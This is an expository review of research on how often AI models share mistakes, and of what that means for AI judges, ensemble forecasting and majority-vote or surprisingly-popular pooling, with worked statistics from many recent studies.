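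Understanding how reports depend on each other can still help an organiser greatly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. For one combination of votes, the correct probability of "yes" is 3.8%, but a method that assumes independence puts it at 96.8%, even when given each judge's exact error rates.

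They also prove that agreement can be informative even when individual votes are not. Suppose each judge calls half of the toxic comments toxic, and half of the harmless ones too, but the judges tend to vote together only on toxic comments. With enough judges, an organiser who knows this can classify the comments almost perfectly. If he doesn't know which kind of comment the judges tend to agree on, he can still sort the comments into two piles, but he can't tell from the votes which pile is toxic.

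## How often do AI models make the same mistake?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes than weak models do. Researchers can measure this only on questions with answer keys, because without a key they can't tell whether models that agree are right or wrong. Even with a key, models can be marked wrong on the same question without sharing a false belief, because the key is faulty, the question is hard or the outcome was surprising.

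### Picking the same wrong option

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. If both are wrong and each picks a wrong option at random, they will match a third of the time. A higher rate means something draws them to the same wrong options. Looking only at questions both models get wrong keeps accurate models from seeming alike just because they are usually right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to the models on two public leaderboards. The last two columns show how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

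| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The chance rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because one unusual human rating would make all the models look wrong at once.

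When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a larger difference than company did. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will match on 60% of the Helm questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raises the prediction by 5 points.

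Shared errors distort any score that treats one model's answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of questions, another model is right on 60%, and the other model also misses every question the judge misses. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will mark 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% of the weaker model's answers as correct. A model that is always right would get 80%. The weaker model is really 40 points less accurate than the perfect one, but its score is only 8 points lower. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

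### Adjusting for accuracy and difficulty

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a broader measure, which also counts agreement on right answers. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA compares how much two models agree with how much they would agree by chance. To measure observed agreement on a question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. It then averages over questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65.3%. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more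 than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models had more similar answers, even after the adjustment. Judge models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One version of Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

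CAPA can be high even when models share no misconception. Suppose two models answer the same 80% of questions correctly, and on the rest each picks one of the three wrong options at random. They agree on 86.7% of the questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.62, because they miss the same questions. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they match on a third of their joint errors, the rate expected by chance. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

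A different weakness of Kim and colleagues' measure is that it doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Two models may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is the obvious mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. The typical pair still shared wrong answers more often than expected, scoring about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the expected rate and 1 is the maximum. Some of that excess may come from question difficulty, since their baseline assumes that the questions one model gets wrong are unrelated to those the other gets wrong.

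This correction helps to find two models that differ more than most, but is less useful for detecting a misconception shared by every model. If all 38 models answered "Sydney", their matching answers would count as normal under the correction. An organiser worried about shared misconceptions should therefore look at the uncorrected rate as well.

### When the answer key is wrong

When models agree on an answer that is scored as wrong, it is sometimes because the answer is correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) studied 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind much of Goel and colleagues' data. Every pair of models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance. All 37 models missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions, and on seven of those, at least 36 models gave the same answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one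 option was correct.

Faulty answer keys can also make the errors of accurate models look more correlated than those of weak ones. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions, and two models each score 92% against it. If both models answer those questions correctly, both will be marked wrong, and their recorded errors will have a correlation of about 0.36 even if their real mistakes are independent. For two models that score 66%, the correlation would be no more than about 0.06, because errors in the key account for a much smaller share of their recorded errors.

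The models in Kim and colleagues' study made many real mistakes, so faulty answer keys probably explain little of the agreement between them. Faulty keys matter more for models that get nearly everything right.

### Newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each model judged which of two responses was better, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. Each question had only one wrong answer, so they could correlate the models' errors directly, counting a mistake as 1 and a correct choice as 0.

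On 400 pairs of responses from a collection called RewardBench, the three judges were 91–93% accurate and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of the pairs. A correlation of 0.56 raises that to about 4.8%. A group of ten judges, which Hossain and colleagues made by giving five small open-weight models two different prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.)

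Faulty labels on about 4.7% of the pairs would be enough to produce the whole correlation of 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but they ran this check on the ten weaker judges. Their second collection, 300 pairs about safety, is more informative. The three newer models were only 71% accurate on it, with a correlation of 0.60. For faulty labels alone to produce that correlation, about a fifth of them would have to be wrong. This is less plausible, though people often disagree about which response is safer, and the models may share a view that the labels don't reflect.

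Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. Or they might never all fail together, with exactly two failing on each of three-quarters of the questions and none failing on the rest.

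Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%.

The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave a group of models 79 multiple-choice science questions, and for each question at least one model chose the right option. With the options removed, all the models got the same ten questions wrong. Some models may have guessed the right option in the multiple-choice version, which would hide a gap in knowledge that they all had. However, a panel of five AI judges graded the free-form answers, so some of the ten failures could be mistakes by the judges.

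Numerical estimates can show the direction of an error as well as its presence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. All 15 tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This isn't necessarily a misconception, since a middling guess can be sensible when a model has little idea of the answer.

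Fortuna and Bertalanič still found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between the average errors of two different models after removing the effect of the models' shared caution and limiting the influence of extreme questions. They also flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions made little difference.

### Forecasts that miss together

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probability forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that gives an event a 70% chance has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

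The correlation between the errors of any two of the three models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three models were confident and correct. The average hardly changed, at 0.78. He concluded that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". By contrast, he said, human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

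The models Spiro tested are now old, and studies of newer ones have mostly compared the forecasts themselves. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.94. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. But similar forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since any two people who follow football will give a strong team a high chance of beating a weak one.

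### The problem of a shared outcome

Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, but he calculated those errors by subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast. This makes errors correlate even if the forecasters have nothing else in common, so the figure does not measure shared bias.

Suppose two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. After each toss, both have the same error, either −0.5 or +0.5. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake.

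The forecasters don't even need to know anything. Suppose two people ignore the coin and type random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is almost as high as the figure for the three AI models.

A better benchmark is a pair of calibrated forecasters who share no evidence. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. They share no evidence if their forecasts are independent given the outcome. Let v be the variance of the outcomes, which is s(1 − s) if a share s of the questions resolve yes. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the two people's forecasts, and B₁ and B₂ their Brier scores.

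For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier score is B = v − V, and the covariance between forecast and outcome is V. The two people's forecasts are related only through the outcome, so their covariance is V₁V₂/v. The covariance of their errors is therefore

V₁V₂/v − V₁ − V₂ + v = (v − V₁)(v − V₂)/v = B₁B₂/v

Dividing by the standard deviations of the errors, √B₁ and √B₂, gives the correlation:

r = √(B₁B₂) / v

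The three models had Brier scores of 0.183 (GPT-4o), 0.161 (Claude) and 0.182 (Gemini). The table compares Spiro's correlations with this benchmark.

| Pair | Measured | Benchmark if 50% resolve yes | Benchmark if 35% resolve yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

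The benchmark is lowest when half of the questions resolve yes. Forecasters with these Brier scores would therefore have an average correlation of at least 0.70 even if they were calibrated and shared no evidence. The actual models were not well calibrated, so the comparison is rough and doesn't rule out shared errors. But a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence for shared errors.

The comparison with people is doubtful for the same reason. By this formula, two equally good forecasters could have a correlation of 0.3 only if their Brier scores were 0.075 or lower. The Metaculus community's combined forecast scored 0.084 on these questions, and the typical member was probably less accurate. Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, that paper used economists' forecasts of quantities such as inflation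 and GDP, so the range may be based on a different statistic.

*TimeSeek* (2026) compared the absolute errors of ten models with those of prediction markets and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41. Absolute errors ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low, so the two people typing random numbers would have a correlation of zero on this measure, instead of 0.75. Because the two studies used different statistics, they don't show that models have much more in common with each other than with markets.

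Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error than the correlation. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. With 568 questions, luck would typically shift these averages by only about 2 points. The correlation is unaffected by these averages, so it would be the same if all three models had been unbiased.

An organiser could also compare the models' forecasts only on questions with the same outcome, for example by checking whether the models gave high probabilities to the same events among those that didn't happen. Random numbers would show no correlation in this test, but the forecasts of two well-informed forecasters would, because some events that didn't happen really were more likely than others. Nobody can observe the true probability of an event that occurs only once, so even this test can't fully separate shared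 bias from shared knowledge.

### How many forecasters is a group worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number, the effective number of forecasters, is easy to calculate for a simple average.

Suppose k forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by k²:

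variance of the average = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, n approaches 1/r. The table shows how quickly extra forecasters stop helping.

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
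| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, three models count as about 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3 for three models, but that is the limit however many models are added. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their three newer judges count as 1.41 independent ones, and the ten weaker judges as 3.5. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, thirty answers from the same model count as 1.10 independent answers, and thirty answers with the correlation they found between different models count as 1.65.

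The formula assumes that errors average zero, so it doesn't count a bias that everyone shares, which averaging can't remove.

A low effective number also doesn't show that forecasters have the same information. For fair coin tosses it is always 1, because averaging can't improve on 50%. With a correlation of 0.70, even a million calibrated forecasters who share no evidence would count as only 1.43. Yet an organiser who knew that their evidence was independent could combine it and become almost certain of each outcome.

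Suppose yes and no are equally likely to begin with, and two of these forecasters each give yes a probability of 80%. Each has evidence that favours yes by 4 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%. But the average of their forecasts is 80%. The effective number describes only how much an organiser gains by averaging.

### Why models share errors

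Having the same developer explains only a small part of the correlation. In a group of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on a mixture of easier tests. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. An organiser who buys models from several companies may therefore get little extra diversity.

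The evidence on architecture, the basic design of the network, is mixed. When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 8 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture. But Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that replacing the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use, with a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

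Similar post-training is another possible cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Different developers use similar methods, which could push their models towards similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models that had received this kind of training. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on about 200 comparisons, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Commercial models receive far more training than that, so the experiment is weak evidence about the companies' methods.

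Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could copy mistakes directly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Distillation or a common base model would explain this, but we can't tell from the answers which, if either, is responsible. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce the influence of distillation, and still found that accurate models' mistakes were more similar.

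Overlapping training text is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes, since developers all draw on much of the public internet. The evidence is indirect. Bradley noticed that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which its developer had trained further on computer code, made unusual errors. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's forecasts may differ from other models' because of the text it learned from.

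Tieman and Markou looked for common patterns in models' writing by compressing their responses to open-ended prompts. If two responses compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they have many sequences in common. They also adjusted for how often each character appeared. Pairs of models with the least similar writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar writing (0.09 compared with 0.17). Similarity in the meaning of their responses barely predicted this agreement. The shared writing patterns could come from training text, but also from post-training or distillation.

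Overlapping training text doesn't easily explain why strong models share so few errors with weak ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model was only 0.07. This is far below the maximum of about 0.5 that was possible given that the small models made about three times as many mistakes. If common falsehoods on the internet were the main cause of shared errors, strong and weak models should both have learned them. The leading models seem to share mistakes that weaker models don't make, or to be marked wrong because of the same faulty labels.

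Finally, the models may have learned their mistakes from people. Spiro compared the average bias of the three models with that of the Metaculus community on five kinds of question. The table gives these biases in percentage points, where a positive number means the forecasts were too high.

| Subject | Models | Community before ChatGPT | Community after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
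| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' biases correlate at 0.87 with the biases the community had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human errors from their training text.

Five subjects are too few to conclude much from. The correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and without technology it falls to 0.55. The technology figure for the earlier period comes from only 16 questions. If unusually few of those events happened, both the models and the community would seem to have been too optimistic about technology, which is the shared-outcome problem again. The correlation after ChatGPT is −0.28, but it is based on only about 60 questions.

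Errors could also pass from models to people. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and found no clear sign that the community had moved towards the models' forecasts more than new evidence would explain. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compared their mistakes, which would directly test the role of training text.

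## Does pooling or voting among AI models find the truth?

Pooled answers from several AI models are usually more accurate than a typical model's answers, but often no more accurate than the best model's. Pooling fails on questions where most of the models make the same mistake, and it adds little when all the answers come from one model. Studies of pooling seem to contradict each other largely because they used different kinds of questions and compared the pooled answer with different alternatives.

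### More answers or more models

The simplest way to pool answers is self-consistency, in which you ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 25 answers will be right 85% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 15% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that when some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that a vote picks the right one shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

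Voting removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B checked altered solutions to mathematics problems, and voting cut its score on one measure from 76% to 32%.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might be common misconceptions. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model made almost no difference, because the model nearly always gave the same answer each time.

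Using different models helps more, but only up to a point. In Li and Hai's theory, each model's answer depends on a hidden score, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. If every model has the same accuracy p, above one half, the error rate of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. (This is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) With that value and 80% accuracy, voting lowers the error rate from 20% to about 14%, and no number of extra models will lower it further.

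### Five pooling rules on four tests

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pooling makes models more truthful when nobody can check their answers. It used five open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions came from four sources: 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense, and 100 forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended.

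Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. In separate prompts, it stated its confidence and predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

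| Test | One answer | Majority | Most confident | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| BoolQ | 69.9 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Com2Sense | 75.6 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| Forecasts | 51.8 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 48.9 | 52.0 |

No rule gave consistent gains for single models or for the pooled 125 answers from all five models. Raising the temperature added little variety, since it changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

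The tests were small, though. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. On BoolQ, for instance, voting raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 74% to 80%, a gain smaller than that margin.

One of the largest losses looks odd. On Com2Sense, voting lowered the accuracy of three models by more than 23 points each, and GPT-OSS 20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. For both figures to be correct, this model's individual answers must have been right at least 39% of the time on the questions its majority got wrong. That is possible but unusual, and a problem in processing the answers may explain part of the drop.

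Every model and every pooling rule was right about half the time on the forecasts. Pooling can't supply knowledge that none of the models has. These were open models from 2025, well behind the current frontier, so their failure is weak evidence about what happens when an organiser pools good forecasters.

Twenty-five answers from one model draw on the same knowledge, so they are unlikely to contain the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule needs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models predicted each other's answers well, but their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

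On Humanity's Last Exam, picking the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is mostly because the exam's makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so the popular answer is usually wrong. Each model's ordinary majority answer was right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so picking the opposite of the majority answer would have worked about as well.

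An organiser without an answer key wouldn't know when to reverse. On BoolQ, the same trick would have turned Qwen3-235B's 72% into 28%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the reversal only as a diagnostic. (They also write in an appendix that the surprisingly popular rule brings large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but their results for individual models show nothing of the kind.)

### Agreement about nothing

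Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. The strings had no correct answers, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain. The highest Cohen's kappa for any pair was about 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two models use all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 means that they match on 51% of the strings instead of the 25% expected by chance.

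Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick "B" can't explain the result. The models must be responding to some of the same features of the strings. Models can therefore agree without having learned anything relevant, true or false.

The experiment is much less informative about why the models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar architectures and shared inductive biases (tendencies to generalise in particular ways). But models that were trained on the same web pages, had similar post-training or came from one developer could also have learned the same patterns of which letter tends to follow which characters. The experiment also doesn't show how much these patterns matter on real questions, where a model has a better basis for its answer.

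### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* comes closest to a replication with recent frontier models, but it tested only simple voting, not the other four rules. Its 15 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

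A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the average model was right on 74.6%. The vote also beat 11 of the 15 models individually. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. An organiser who knows which model is best should use that model, but taking a vote is better than picking a model at random.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of them. The researchers also take the 98.4% as a sign that the group collectively "knows" answers that no vote can recover, but it is no evidence that any model knew the answers the majority missed.

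Some of the shared mistakes came from flawed questions rather than false beliefs. Among the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document the models never received, and one had the contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions where the right option was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a plausible, concrete answer instead.

### A jury of different models

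*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) acted as jurors. Each solved the problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or the other jurors' work. The method picks the solution whose final answer agrees with the most jurors' answers. Liu compared it with Qwen's most common answer and with a single-model verifier, in which Qwen scored each of its solutions out of 10. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right, and how often at least one of the 12 solutions was right.

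| Test | Qwen's most common answer | Qwen marking itself | Jury | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
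| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The jury beat the single-model verifier on all seven tests, although each AIME set has only 30 problems and the difference on AIME 2025 could be luck. The results were similar when DeepSeek wrote the solutions and when Liu used a stronger jury that included Claude Opus 4.8.

This comparison gives the jury one advantage, because its three extra models may simply be better at some of the problems. Liu addressed this by comparing several answers from one model with one answer each from several models, keeping average accuracy the same. Using different models raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the best juror when the jurors' abilities are very unequal.

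According to Liu, the jury succeeded because wrong answers to open-ended problems tend to differ from one another. If four models out of ten find the right number and the other six each give a different wrong number, the right number wins. On a yes-or-no question, the six wrong models would all give the same answer and outvote the four.

He also derives a formula for how often the whole jury agrees on a wrong answer. Let M be the number of jurors, a their accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that a mistaken juror gives the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the rate is

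s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1

The product is the probability that every juror is wrong. For four jurors with 80% accuracy whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 × 0.8 = 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the jury is unanimously wrong 7.0% of the time. If the question is open-ended and s is one half, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer falls to 0.4%.

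In the experiments, the jury was unanimously wrong on 3.0% of GPQA questions, 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions and no AIME questions. Liu examined the six GPQA cases. In two, the jury's answer was right but in a different format from the key. In another, the models gave the right energy per mole, but the key gave it per gram. The clearest shared mistake was on a particle accelerator question, for which all four models (the three jurors and Qwen) calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Overall accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro was far below what these models normally achieve, so grading problems may have affected many more questions.

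Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right. When all four models agreed on a MATH-500 problem, they were right 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for their vote on the full set. The same comparison was 77% to 37% on GPQA and 70% to 46% on MMLU-Pro. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, suggests treating agreement as a warning that a question needs extra checks. On Liu's tests, disagreement would have been the better warning. Agreement is more suspect on a test like Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers chose the questions because models fail them.

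### Looking for surprising answers

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to work without asking models to predict each other's answers. They estimate from a large set of questions how often one model gives an answer when another model gives it, and use those frequencies as the predictions. They prove that if the models beat chance and their errors are independent given the truth, the right answer's expected lead under majority voting is at least as large as under the surprisingly popular rule.

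In their example, four models answer yes-or-no questions. Two are always right and two guess at random. When both guesses are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the wrong answer, because the two accurate models are predicted to agree and their matching votes don't count as surprising.

Ai and colleagues therefore propose an "inverse" rule, which compares each answer's votes with the votes one would expect if the other models had answered differently. This rule differs from the simple reversal that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried, and it picks the right answer in the example. In a simulation with four models whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the inverse rule was right on 90% of two-option questions, majority voting on 85% and the surprisingly popular rule on 80%.

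The gains on real questions were smaller. With GPT-4o and three other older models, majority voting scored 89.3% on MMLU, the inverse rule scored 90.0%, and weighting each model's vote by its estimated accuracy scored 90.4%. Ai and colleagues also used the answer key to pick out questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on only 17% of these, the inverse rule on 19%, and the weighted vote on 25%.

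An earlier study found more promise in surprising answers. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. He measured a single model's probabilities instead of counting votes, and scored each listed answer by

P(answer given the question) / P(answer given only a question mark)

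For example, a model asked which Dutch city houses the government may give Amsterdam too high a probability because people mention it often. Dividing each city's probability as an answer by how likely its name is in general gives The Hague a better chance.

Choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 70B from 37% to 58%. On the questions labelled as misconceptions, a smaller LLaMA-2 model improved from 33% to 73%. But the ordinary method of picking the most probable answer penalises long answers, and correcting only for length raised the 70B model's accuracy to 51%, two-thirds of the gain.

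TruthfulQA also suits this method unusually well because its popular answers are often false. Goel noticed that the score could rise even further when the method favoured rare answers so strongly that the question hardly mattered. The method did badly on questions about misinformation, where the smaller model's score fell from 75% to 8%, often because the listed right answer was "I have no comment". It helped or made little difference on two tests of everyday reasoning that weren't built around misconceptions, so its benefits aren't limited to trick questions. Goel tested only GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now very old.

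### When pooling pays

Question format explains part of the conflict between Liu's results and those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. Liu's largest gains came on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, where wrong answers can vary widely, while the other study's pooling tests allowed only two answers. Even in mathematics, though, most of the mistakes on some problems are the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of 128 problems from two mathematics tests. When the most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65–87% of the wrong answers on MATH, but only 20–63% on the harder AIME problems.

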